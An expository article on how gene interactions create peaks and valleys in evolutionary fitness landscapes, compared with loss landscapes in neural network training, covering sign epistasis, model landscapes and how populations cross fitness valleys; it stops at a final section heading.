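# Fitness valleys in evolution and loss landscapes in neural networks

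## The two landscapes and what moves on them

A fitness landscape assigns every possible genotype, or set of genetic instructions, a number for how well its bearer reproduces. A loss landscape assigns every possible setting of a neural network's parameters a number for how badly the network does on its training data. Biologists have used fitness landscapes since the 1930s to think about how natural selection changes a population, and machine-learning researchers use loss landscapes to think about how training changes a network. Both describe a search that proceeds by small changes, and the shape of the landscape determines where those changes can lead. Evolution tends to climb its landscape, while training descends. This difference in direction is only a convention, since turning either landscape upside down gives one of the other kind.

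### Genotypes, mutations and drift

A genotype here is a string of *L* sites, each holding one letter from a fixed alphabet. DNA has four letters and proteins have twenty. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at exactly one site, so that a single mutation turns one into the other. A stretch of DNA with 1,000 sites has 3,000 neighbours, because each site could change to any of three other letters, and it is one of roughly 10^602 possible strings of that length. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines a fitness landscape as a map from this discrete space of strings to fitness.

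Fitness here means reproductive success, usually relative to the common type in the population. A mutant that leaves on average 1 percent more offspring than the common type has a selection coefficient *s* of 0.01, and one that leaves 1 percent fewer has an *s* of −0.01.

A mutation starts in one individual, when an error changes one site. It has "fixed" if the mutant's descendants multiply until every member of the population carries the new letter, and it is lost if their line dies out. Chance strongly affects which happens, because populations are finite. Even when two variants reproduce equally well on average, some individuals happen to leave three offspring and others none, so the frequencies of the variants change randomly from one generation to the next. This is called genetic drift. It is stronger in smaller populations, for the same reason that the share of heads tends to stray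 further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

How much stronger? Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, start from the standard formula, which goes back to the geneticists Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura. Take a population of constant size *N* whose members carry one copy of each gene, and suppose that all of them count equally as potential parents. The chance that a single new mutant fixes is then

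φ ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

When *s* is very small compared with 1/*N*, this probability comes to 1/*N*, because each of the *N* copies present has the same chance of being the one from which all later copies descend. When *s* is positive and much larger than 1/*N*, but still small, the probability is about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100, however large the population, usually in the first few generations, when only a few copies exist. Joshi and colleagues calculate that about 37 percent of new mutants with a small advantage vanish in the first generation.

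The same formula covers harmful mutations, and there the size of the population makes an enormous difference. With *s* at −0.01 and a population of 1,000, the chance of fixation is about 4 in 100 billion. In a population of 50 it is about 1.2 percent, not far below the 2 percent that a mutation with no effect at all would have. So a small population can take a step downhill that a large one practically never takes by this route. (The formula assumes that the mutation does not itself alter the size of the population. Joshi and colleagues show that the odds can change a good deal when it does.)

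An idealisation that theorists call an adaptive walk will come up often. It assumes that mutations are rare and selection is strong compared with drift, so each new mutation fixes or disappears before the next one that matters arrives. Nearly every individual then has the same genotype nearly all the time, and the population moves from one genotype to a fitter neighbour until no neighbour is fitter. This lets theorists treat a whole population as a point on the landscape, but it leaves out drift and competition among several mutants at once.

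### Parameters, loss and the gradient

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters, written together as θ. The number of parameters ranges from thousands in small networks to billions in large ones.

The loss is an average over the training data. In the notation that Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, use for *n* training examples, it is

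Loss(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an input, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output, y_i is the correct output, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between the two outputs. If the input is a photograph of a cat, the penalty is small when the network gives the label "cat" a high probability and large when it does not.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. Together they point in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The method is practical because a computer can obtain every slope in one backward pass through the network, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once, even with a billion parameters.

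Averaging over all the data at every step would still be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the examples, a mini-batch B, and updates the parameters by the rule

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇Loss_B(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Because the mini-batch is random, the step is partly random too, but the errors average to zero over many draws. For small learning rates, this noise grows with the ratio of the learning rate to the mini-batch size.

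Mini-batch noise resembles genetic drift in that both come from sampling and both weaken as the sample grows. But drift acts on how common each variant is in a population, whereas mini-batch noise changes the parameters of one network, more in some directions than in others. Huang and Deng describe the noise as tending to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply, although they add that the approximation behind this can be poor in practice.

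### Hollows, passes and flats

A landscape with two parameters is enough to illustrate the vocabulary. It can be pictured as terrain in which east–west position is one parameter, north–south position is the other, and height is the loss. In this example, the terrain has two hollows, a western one with its floor at height 4 and an eastern one with its floor at height 1. A ridge runs north and south between them, and its lowest point, a pass, is at height 6. Flat tableland at height 10 surrounds the whole area.

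Every small step from the floor of the western hollow goes up, so the floor is a local optimum, a point that no small change improves, even though lower ground lies just over the ridge. For loss, a local optimum is called a minimum. The pass is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there, as it is on the floor of the hollow, but the ground falls to the east and west and rises to the north and south. A walker who came down exactly along the crest of the ridge would stop at the pass, but the slightest push to either side would send the walker downhill again. The tableland is a plateau, a region where small changes make almost no difference. Its slope is close to zero, so the gradient gives little indication of where the hollows are.

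The same country turned upside down is a fitness landscape. The hollows become hills, with the western peak lower than the eastern one, and the ridge becomes a valley. The pass is still a saddle, and it is the easiest crossing between the hills. But a population on the western peak would have to go down first to cross it.

A landscape over strings of letters has no slopes in the strict sense. A peak is a genotype with no fitter neighbour, and a plateau is a connected set of neighbouring genotypes with the same or nearly the same fitness. Saddles have no exact counterpart, and the closest is a genotype with some fitter neighbours and some less fit ones. Such a genotype is not a trap, because a step to a fitter neighbour is available.

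### Wright's picture and the problem he drew from it

The American geneticist Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, presented the landscape of peaks and valleys at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in 1932. Gavrilets, in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, describes the paper as a nontechnical account of mathematics that Wright had published the year before. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, cites Wright's recollection that he included the pictures because the organiser of the congress, E. M. East, was afraid that biologists would miss the point without them.

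Wright began by counting possible gene combinations. Geneticists then knew of about 400 mutations in fruit flies and guessed that higher organisms had 1,000 genes or more. Even these modest figures give far more combinations than there are particles in the universe, so any actual population contains only a tiny fraction of them. Wright drew the simplest cases as networks of points. Five genes with two versions each give 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. Drawing this network faithfully takes five dimensions, plus a sixth for what Wright called adaptive value. He estimated that a real species would need about 9,000 dimensions. He still drew a flat contour map, with unlabelled axes, and marked hills and valleys on it.

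On a rugged landscape, Wright wrote, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but there may be any number of higher peaks across the valleys. Because selection favours the fitter variant at each step, it then keeps the population on the peak it has reached. For Wright, *the* problem of evolution was how a species could keep finding its way from lower peaks to higher ones. He thought this needed "some trial and error mechanism on a grand scale", and he proposed one that relied on genetic drift in small, partly separate groups.

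One of Pigliucci's two complaints about fitness landscapes is that they cannot be drawn accurately on paper. No flat layout can surround each genotype with just those that differ from it by one gene, so the contour lines have no clear meaning. That seems right, but it is more an objection to the map than to the problem the map illustrates. "Neighbour" and "peak" have exact definitions for strings of genes, and a string with no fitter neighbour is a peak whether or not anyone can draw it. The flat map cannot show how common peaks are when there are thousands of directions instead of two.

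The other objection is that being stuck on a low fitness peak may not be a problem. Selection removes what does not work, and a species that survives well enough on a low peak does not need to reach a higher one. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that evolution must progress, but it leaves open whether a population can get from one peak to another. Which possible organisms ever come to exist depends on whether it can.

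### Where the two cases differ

Wright's difficulty seems general enough to apply to any search by small improvements, including neural network training. But the main differences between evolution and training may affect whether it carries over.

| | Evolution | Training by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Discrete: strings one mutation apart | Continuous: parameters can move by any small amount |
| What moves | A population, often spread over several genotypes | A single point, one setting of all the parameters |
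| Source of each step | Trial mutations, sorted afterwards by selection and drift | A gradient, computed for every parameter at once |
| Objective | Fitness, which changes with the environment and with other organisms | Loss on a given set of data, usually fixed |

None of these contrasts is absolute. Because environments change, some biologists talk of fitness "seascapes", whose peaks move over time, but laboratory experiments can hold conditions nearly constant. The loss surface depends on the data, and Huang and Deng point out that it can shift when the training procedure changes.

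Theorists dispute the contrast between trial mutations and a computed gradient more than any other. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes SGD as a form of cumulative selection on the parameters. One objection is that the gradient biases the variation, whereas mutation is supposed to be blind. The paper answers by comparing SGD with selective breeding, where a breeder controls the variation among the offspring. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) fits natural selection and gradient descent into one mathematical form, in which a step is a gradient-like force, rescaled differently in different directions.

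The biological half of that claim is older than it sounds. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, cites an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s for traits that vary continuously, such as body size:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

The left side is the change in the population's average traits over one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and the matrix G records the heritable variation in each trait and how the traits vary together. The equation describes gradient ascent. When larger individuals leave more offspring, for example, the population's average moves up the slope without any organism calculating it. Grimmer proves that SGD with an added noise term of a particular shape, representing drift, faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population.

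The proof assumes that genotypes vary continuously, so it removes the difference in the third row of the table by ignoring the one in the first. Lande's equation also shows a practical difference. The matrix G multiplies the gradient, so a population responds only in directions in which its members already vary, whereas a backward pass computes a slope for every parameter, whether or not anything has been tried in that direction.

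The slope at the top of Wright's lower peak is zero, so an exact gradient would leave a population stuck there, just as blind mutation and selection do. If networks get stuck less often, the reason may be the shape of the loss landscape as much as the search method. Huang and Deng review theoretical work suggesting that poor minima become very rare in high dimensions while saddles become common, but this work rests on assumptions that nobody has verified for the networks people actually train.

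The answer affects which internal structures evolution and training can reach, as well as the final score. Two organisms can be equally fit with quite different anatomy, and two networks can have the same loss but use different circuits, meaning sets of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some of these structures have parts that are useful from the start, but a search that accepts only improvements may never assemble those whose parts are worth little, or do harm, until the rest are in place.

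## How gene interactions create peaks and valleys

The simplest case of mutations that help only in combination involves two sites in a gene. The first site holds the letter *a* or *A*, the second holds *b* or *B*, and the population starts as *ab*. The four possible genotypes form a square with *AB* at the corner opposite *ab*, so the population can reach *AB* by two direct paths, through *Ab* or through *aB*.

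If the mutations acted independently, the gain from having both would equal the sum of the two separate gains. Epistasis is any departure from this, and its size is

e = f(AB) + f(ab) − f(Ab) − f(aB)

where f stands for fitness. Rearranged, *e* is the effect of mutation A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. It is also the effect of B with A present minus its effect without A.

### Magnitude, sign and reciprocal sign

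Suppose that *ab* has fitness 1.00, *Ab* 0.95, *aB* 0.97 and *AB* 1.10. Then *e* is 1.10 + 1.00 − 0.95 − 0.97 = 0.18. Mutation A lowers fitness by 0.05 alone but raises it by 0.13 when B is present. Mutation B lowers fitness by 0.03 alone but raises it by 0.15 when A is present. Each mutation changes the sign of the other's effect, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. Whichever mutation comes first lowers fitness, so an adaptive walk that starts at *ab* stays there. Within this square, *ab* and *AB* are both peaks, and the two single mutants are the valley between them.

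If *Ab* is raised to 1.05 and the other values stay the same, *e* falls to 0.08. Mutation A now helps with or without B, while B still does harm alone and helps after A. Biologists call this simple sign epistasis, because only one of the two mutations has an effect that changes sign. Gaining A and then B raises fitness from 1.00 to 1.05 to 1.10, and *AB* is the only peak. A population at *aB* can reach it directly by gaining A, but it can also take a detour by losing B, gaining A and then regaining B, with fitness rising at each step. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (Ribeca, Castro and colleagues, 2026) proves that uphill routes with such reversals exist exactly when a landscape contains simple sign epistasis.

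Magnitude epistasis changes the size of a mutation's effect but not whether the mutation helps or harms. If *Ab* has fitness 1.05, *aB* 1.03 and *AB* 1.26, then *e* is 0.18, the same as in the example with the valley, yet fitness rises at every step whichever mutation comes first. Whether there is a valley therefore depends on how *e* compares with the mutations' separate effects. If A alone changes fitness by *s*, then A changes it by *s* + *e* when B is present, and the sign flips only if *e* is opposite in sign to *s* and larger in magnitude. Reciprocal sign epistasis requires this condition to hold for both mutations.

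The value of *e* also depends on the scale used for fitness. Geneticists often work with the logarithm of fitness because growth advantages multiply. Switching to logarithms can create or remove a small *e*, but it cannot change which of two neighbours is fitter, so sign epistasis remains.

Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, introduced the distinction between sign and magnitude epistasis. A genotype that differs from the fittest one at *d* sites has *d*! direct routes to it (*d* × (*d* − 1) × … × 1), one for each order of the mutations. Weinreich and colleagues proved that fitness rises at every step of every such route, from every genotype, if and only if the landscape has no sign epistasis. Without sign epistasis, the better letter at each site is the same whatever the other sites hold, so each correction raises fitness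 whenever it occurs.

### What a second peak requires

Simple sign epistasis blocks some routes but leaves a single peak that every genotype can reach. A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis, as Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues showed in *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2011).

A short argument makes the theorem plausible when each site has two possible letters and no two neighbours have equal fitness. Any route of single mutations from one peak to another starts with a step down and ends with a step up, so it must include a low point, a genotype less fit than the ones just before and after it. These three genotypes are three corners of a square. If the fourth corner is fitter than the low point, the route can pass through that corner instead, with any resulting loop cut out. Each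 such change raises or shortens the route, and there are finitely many genotypes, so the process must end. Since every route between two peaks has a low point, the process can end only at a square whose fourth corner is no fitter than the low point. These two opposite corners are then less fit than the other two, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

A landscape with *n* peaks has at least *n* − 1 reciprocal squares. Saona and colleagues proved this in 2022 using discrete Morse theory, a branch of topology. Riehl, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrences of Reciprocal Sign Epistasis in Single- and Multi-Peaked Theoretical Fitness Landscapes*, proved it independently for two-letter sites by dividing the landscape in half. For any two peaks, the genotypes that mix their letters include a reciprocal square involving a site where the peaks differ. Sorting all genotypes by their letter at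 that site gives two halves, each with at least one peak. If one half has *j* peaks and the other *n* − *j*, the same reasoning shows that they contain at least *j* − 1 and *n* − *j* − 1 squares. The original square has genotypes in both halves, so it isn't included in either count, and adding it gives a total of at least *n* − 1.

The converse is false, because a third site can provide a path around the valley. Suppose the first worked example has a third site that starts as *c*, and changing it to *C* gives *abC* a fitness of 1.02, *AbC* 1.04, *aBC* 1.03 and *ABC* 1.07. Both orders of gaining *A* and *B* are still blocked while the third site stays *c*. But the population can now gain *C*, then *A*, then *B*, and finally lose *C* again, with fitness rising from 1.00 to 1.02, 1.04, 1.07 and 1.10. The three-site landscape has only one peak.

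Riehl and colleagues construct a landscape that has only one peak even though most of its squares are reciprocal. Half of the landscape is an "egg box", in which every square is reciprocal and, on its own, every second genotype would be a peak. None of these genotypes is a peak in the full landscape, because one further mutation moves any of them into the other half, where every genotype is fitter. The fitter half is built in the same way, and the pattern repeats down to a last small piece with a single peak. About 64 percent of all squares are reciprocal with 10 sites, and about 96 percent with 100 sites.

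Such landscapes are contrived, but they show that reciprocal sign epistasis does not always produce several peaks. Poelwijk and colleagues argue that no condition on local interactions could guarantee several peaks. A condition on the whole landscape can, however. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Crona and colleagues that a landscape has at least two peaks if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis and no simple sign epistasis. The proof does not apply to the three-site example above because the four squares in which C changes have simple sign epistasis.

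In a more ordinary landscape, the number of peaks depends partly on the strength of epistasis. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, measure epistasis by γ, the correlation between a mutation's effect on one genotype and its effect on a neighbouring one. Without epistasis, γ is 1. For a broad class of random landscapes in which no site has a special role, the expected number of peaks depends only on γ and the size of the landscape, and the share of reciprocal squares is (2/π) arcsin((1 − γ)/2). How the interactions are spread over the sites also matters. Grouping them into separate blocks of sites raises the number of peaks slightly. Confining them to a few sites sharply reduces it, even if the average amount of epistasis is the same, because each of the remaining sites has one best letter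 and adds no peaks.

Poelwijk and colleagues expect reciprocal sign epistasis to be widespread in nature because molecular interactions are specific. If a protein must fit its partner as a key fits a lock, changing either one alone spoils the fit, while a matching change in both can restore it. *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis in an empirically determined genotype-phenotype landscape* (2010) reports such a case in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, involving a protein that switches genes off and the stretch of DNA it binds.

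### When some mutations do nothing

The argument for Poelwijk's theorem depends on the assumption that no two neighbours are equally fit. Ivankov and Zorin (2026) show in *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations* that the theorem in its original form fails without this assumption. One example is a three-site landscape with a flat-floored valley, where the starting genotype has fitness 1.00, the triple mutant has 1.10, and all six genotypes in between have 0.95. The starting genotype and the triple mutant are both peaks. Along any direct route between them, the first mutation is harmful, the second is neutral and the third is helpful, so no mutation switches from harmful to helpful within a single square.

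Reciprocal sign epistasis reappears if two of the mutations count as one composite mutation. The composite and the remaining mutation each lower fitness to 0.95 alone, but together they raise it to 1.10. Ivankov and Zorin prove that a landscape with several peaks always contains reciprocal sign epistasis in this wider sense. They also point out that fitness measurements are noisy, so many small effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an experimenter may be unable to demonstrate reciprocal sign epistasis even in a landscape with several peaks.

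### Five mutations in a resistance gene

Until the 2000s, almost all of this was theory. Srivastava and colleagues credit Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, with starting the recent surge of measurement. The study concerns a bacterial gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin and related antibiotics. Earlier work had found five mutations that together raise resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, by a factor of about 100,000. Four of them change the protein, and the fifth, in DNA outside the coding part, makes the cell produce about 2.5 times as much of the protein.

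Five mutations can be combined in 2^5 = 32 ways and acquired in 5! = 120 orders. Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 variants, put them into *E. coli* and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand with each one. They counted an order as accessible only if each of its five steps increased resistance, and 18 of the 120 orders met this criterion.

The accessible orders are not equally likely either. If every available improvement is equally likely to fix next, four orders account for half of all evolutionary runs. If larger improvements are more likely to fix, which is more realistic, just two orders account for half. The most likely order under the equal-chance assumption raises resistance from 0.088 micrograms per millilitre to 1.4, 360, 2,100, 2,900 and finally 4,100.

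Only one of the five mutations, G238S, increased resistance in all 16 combinations of the other four. It makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. Another mutation, M182T, has roughly the opposite effects, making the enzyme slightly worse at breaking down cefotaxime but more stable. M182T has no measurable benefit on the original gene, but once G238S has made the enzyme less stable, adding M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. The sign epistasis arises because each mutation alters several properties of the same molecule, and Weinreich and colleagues expect the same of proteins in general.

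Despite the 102 blocked orders, this landscape has a single peak. Every variant that lacks any of the five mutations can be improved by at least one mutation, so a population cannot get trapped before it has all five. The measured values even include what looks like a reciprocal square. In a gene that already carries the mutation A42G, either E104K or M182T raises resistance from 0.088 to 1.4, but both together give only 0.80. A population can still evolve past this point because G238S greatly improves all of these variants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interactions restrict the order of evolution, but it provides no evidence that they trap populations on low peaks. Its scope is also narrow, since the five mutations were known in advance to work well together, resistance to one drug stands in for fitness, and the count leaves out routes with neutral steps, reversals or other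 mutations.

### Three model landscapes

The complete landscape of even a short gene is far too large to measure, so theorists study random landscapes whose statistics they can calculate.

The House of Cards model gives every genotype a random fitness, drawn independently. Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced it for genotypes of finite length in 1987. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, trace the name to an earlier paper by John Kingman, who imagined each mutation as knocking down the biochemical "house of cards" that evolution had built. A genotype with *L* sites and two possible letters at each site has *L* neighbours, and it is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, give the probability of this as 1/(*L* + 1), since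 each of the *L* + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. A third of all squares are reciprocal, because the second-fittest corner is equally likely to be any of the other three, and only one of those is opposite the fittest. Real landscapes are smoother than this because a mutant usually resembles its parent.

The NK model restores some of that resemblance. Fitness is the sum of *L* contributions, one for each site (*N* is the number of sites, here called *L*). Each contribution depends on the letter at its own site and the letters at *K* other sites, with a random value drawn for each combination of letters. A mutation redraws only the contributions that involve its site. When *K* = 0, there is no epistasis and the landscape has one peak. When *K* = *L* − 1, every mutation redraws all the contributions, and the model becomes the House of Cards. The modeller also chooses whether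 each site interacts with its nearest neighbours, with random sites, or with all the others in a separate block. Hwang and colleagues show that this choice changes both the number of peaks and the routes available, although Kauffman thought it made almost no difference to how far an adaptive walk gets before it stops.

The Rough Mount Fuji model adds random variation to a smooth peak. Fitness falls by a fixed amount *s* for each site at which a genotype differs from a reference genotype, and every genotype also receives an independent random amount. When *s* is zero, the model is the same as the House of Cards. Ribeca and colleagues analyze the case where the random part is uniform between 0 and some maximum. If *s* is at least as large as the maximum, there is no sign epistasis. If *s* is half the maximum, about 27 percent of squares have simple sign epistasis and 8 percent have reciprocal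 sign epistasis. They also find that simple sign epistasis is more common than reciprocal in most models when epistasis is weak, and in measured landscapes with weak epistasis. Interactions of moderate strength thus block particular orders of mutation more often than they create the conditions for a second peak.

### The same quantity on a loss surface

The definition of *e* carries over to a neural network, with loss in place of fitness and changes to two parameters in place of two mutations. If the changes δ₁ and δ₂ are small, then

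Loss(θ₁ + δ₁, θ₂ + δ₂) + Loss(θ₁, θ₂) − Loss(θ₁ + δ₁, θ₂) − Loss(θ₁, θ₂ + δ₂) ≈ H₁₂ δ₁ δ₂

where H₁₂ is the mixed second derivative, the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as the other parameter moves. It plays the part of pairwise epistasis.

Parameter changes can be made smaller, whereas mutations cannot, because there is nothing halfway between one genetic letter and another. If two parameter changes are made ten times smaller, their separate effects become about ten times smaller, but their interaction becomes a hundred times smaller. For example, with the loss −0.5*x* − 0.5*y* + 2*xy*, starting from *x* = *y* = 0, raising either parameter by 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, but raising both by 1 increases it by 1, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. With steps of 0.01, each change lowers the loss by 0.005, and both together lower it by 0.0098, almost the sum of their separate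 effects. Gradient descent with a very small step therefore responds only to the first derivatives at each point, and it recomputes them before interactions have had much effect.

Interactions between small weight changes matter most near points where the gradient is zero, because the separate effects of the changes vanish there. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and its loss is (1 − *w*₁*w*₂)². When both weights are zero, changing either alone leaves the loss at 1, but setting both to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.98. The starting point is a saddle, because setting one weight to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises the loss to about 1.02.

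## Crossing a valley by drift, rare double mutants and divided populations

An adaptive walk that reaches the lower of two peaks never leaves it, but real populations sometimes do, either by drift or because they contain several mutants at once. The time this takes depends strongly on population size and is longest at intermediate sizes.

The simplest valley has three types. Type 0 is the present genotype, with fitness 1. Type 1 has one mutation and fitness 1 − *d*, where *d* is the cost of that mutation on its own. Type 2 has both mutations and fitness 1 + *s*. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculate how long a population of *N* individuals takes to get from type 0 to type 2. In the simplest version, individuals of type 0 mutate to type 1 at a rate *m* per generation, type 1 mutates to type 2 at the same rate, and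 nothing mutates back. (A pair of sites has two possible intermediates, *Ab* and *aB*. If both have a clear cost, the rates of crossing through each simply add up.)

In the fixation formula given earlier, a new mutant with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of taking over. In the model that Weissman and colleagues use, the chance is about *s*, because individuals divide and die at random moments, which makes the number of offspring more variable and drift about twice as strong. The formulas below follow that model except where stated.

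### Sequential fixation

In a small population, type 1 can spread to every individual by drift, and type 2 can then arise and replace it. This is sequential fixation. The chance that a single new type 1 mutant takes over is

ρ = (e^d − 1) / (e^(Nd) − 1)

This chance is close to the neutral value of 1/*N* when *Nd* is much smaller than 1, and close to *d* e^(−Nd) when *Nd* is much larger than 1. In the second case, it falls exponentially as the population grows. If *d* is 1 percent, adding 100 individuals divides the chance by about 2.7.

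The population produces *Nm* new type 1 mutants per generation, so it waits 1/(*Nmρ*) generations on average for one that will take over. Once everyone is type 1, a type 2 mutant has an advantage of *s* + *d* over the rest, and the second wait is about 1/(*Nm*(*s* + *d*)) generations. The total is

T ≈ 1/(Nmρ) + 1/(Nm(s + d))

The first term usually dominates. When type 1 is neutral, that term is 1/*m* for any population size, because a larger population produces more mutants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over.

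### Stochastic tunnelling

In a large population, type 1 practically never takes over, but small lineages of it keep appearing and dying out. If a member of one of these lineages gains the second mutation in time, type 2 can take over while type 1 is still rare. Iwasa and colleagues named this stochastic tunnelling in 2004. (*Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where both mutations arise in a single generation, which is much less likely.)

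Weissman and colleagues derive the rate from the history of a single lineage. Suppose first that type 1 is neutral. A new lineage lasts more than *T* generations with a chance of about 1/*T*, and a lineage that lasts this long typically grows to about *T* individuals. With *T* individuals over *T* generations, it has about *T*² opportunities to produce a type 2 mutant. Each opportunity succeeds with a chance of *ms*, since the mutation has to occur and the new mutant then has to avoid being lost by chance. Success becomes likely once *T*² reaches 1/(*ms*), so the lineage has to last about 1/√(*ms*) generations. The chance of lasting that long, and so the chance that a new type 1 mutant leads to success, is about

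p ≈ √(ms)

Most successful crossings therefore come from rare lineages that happen to grow very large.

If type 1 has a clear cost, selection keeps a lineage from growing much beyond 1/*d* individuals or lasting much longer than 1/*d* generations. A new lineage gets that far with a chance of about *d*, which gives it about 1/*d*² opportunities. Its chance of success is then *ms*/*d*², and multiplying by *d* gives

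p ≈ ms/d

Both results are limits of one formula, *p* ≈ (−*d* + √(*d*² + 4*ms*))/2. The fitness disadvantage *d* matters only if it is large compared with 2√(*ms*). So a mutation can be far too harmful to fix by drift and still count as neutral for tunnelling. For example, with *m* = 0.00001 and *s* = 0.1, a disadvantage of 0.01 percent reduces *p* only from 0.001 to 0.00095. In a population of 100,000, the same disadvantage reduces the chance of fixation from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200 million.

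When *Nm* is well below 1, the expected wait for a successful type 1 mutant is 1/(*Nmp*) generations. Tunnelling becomes more likely than sequential fixation above the population size where *p* equals *ρ*. That size is about 1/√(*ms*) for a neutral intermediate and (1/*d*) ln(*d*²/(*ms*)) for one with a clear but small fitness disadvantage.

### The same valley at four population sizes

When *m* = 0.00001, *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.01, *ρ* is 0.0058 in a population of 100, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutation. The chance of tunnelling is 0.0001, so almost every crossing happens by sequential fixation. Type 1 takes over after about 171,000 generations and type 2 after another 9,000, or 180,000 in all.

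In a population of 1,000,000, the chance that a given type 1 mutant takes over by drift is a decimal with more than 4,300 zeros after the point. But ten new type 1 mutants arise in every generation, and selection removes them slowly enough that about 1,000 are present at any time. Together they produce a type 2 mutant about once in 100 generations, and one in ten of these survives. The expected wait is therefore about 1,000 generations. (With *Nm* at 10, lineages overlap, and the formula for isolated lineages no longer applies in general. For an intermediate with a clear cost, however, Weissman and colleagues find that the answer is the same.)

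The two routes are equally likely at a population size of about 460. Their combined rate is lowest, and so the wait is longest, at a size of about 650.

| Population size | Main route | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sequential fixation | 180,000 |
| 650 | Mostly tunnelling | 1,300,000 |
| 10,000 | Tunnelling | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Tunnelling | 1,000 |

A population of 100 thus crosses this valley sooner than one of 5,000. Wright's view that small populations have an advantage holds in this range but not for very large populations, which cross fastest of all. Weissman and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting, and the results closely matched their formulas. The largest error was about 30 percent, for nearly neutral intermediates when *Nm* was close to 1.

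One of the better natural examples of populations crossing a valley with a fitness loss of about 1 percent involves transfer RNA in the mitochondria of mammals. Paired letters hold the folded molecule's stems together. Replacing one good pair with another takes two mutations, either of which breaks the pair on its own. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, cite an estimate by Meer and colleagues that such switches cross valleys as deep as 2*Nd* = 50, at least ten times deeper than sequential fixation would allow. With the effective population size of 2,500 that Nelson and Grishin assume for human mitochondria, that depth corresponds to the fitness loss of about 1 percent.

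Nelson and Grishin then simulated the evolution of a small model protein with 16 amino acids. Over a period equivalent to about six million years of human evolution, around 3 percent of sampled genes crossed a valley deeper than 2*Nd* = 28. They extrapolate that about 10 percent of genes twice as long would do so. But in the deepest crossings, a second mutation at the same site largely compensated for the harmful one by restoring an amino acid similar to the original. These crossings show that a lineage can survive a deep valley, but they leave the protein little changed.

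### Wider valleys

Some adaptations need three or more mutations before any benefit appears. For a valley with two neutral intermediates, the same reasoning applies twice. A double mutant's chance of success is √(*ms*), so a single mutant's chance is √(*m*√(*ms*)). With the values of *m* and *s* used above, this is 0.0001, which is ten times less than for a valley with one neutral intermediate, not the 100,000 times less that one might expect from an extra mutation.

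A lineage large enough to produce one successful mutant isn't much less likely to arise than a slightly smaller one. But the population has to be large enough to contain such a lineage, in this case well over 10,000 individuals. In smaller populations, the first neutral mutation may fix by drift, and the population may then cross the rest of the valley by tunnelling. The intermediates also have to be closer to neutral than in a narrower valley, because a lineage that has to grow larger is more exposed to selection.

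The chance of success is much lower when the intermediates are harmful, because each additional step multiplies it by *m*/*d*. With a fitness disadvantage of 1 percent at each step, the chance falls from 0.0001 for two mutations to 0.0000001 for three and 0.0000000001 for four. So the depth of a valley matters more as it gets wider. A large population may be able to evolve a complex adaptation this way if the intermediates are nearly neutral, but it has practically no chance if they are all noticeably harmful.

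### Why medium-sized populations are the greediest

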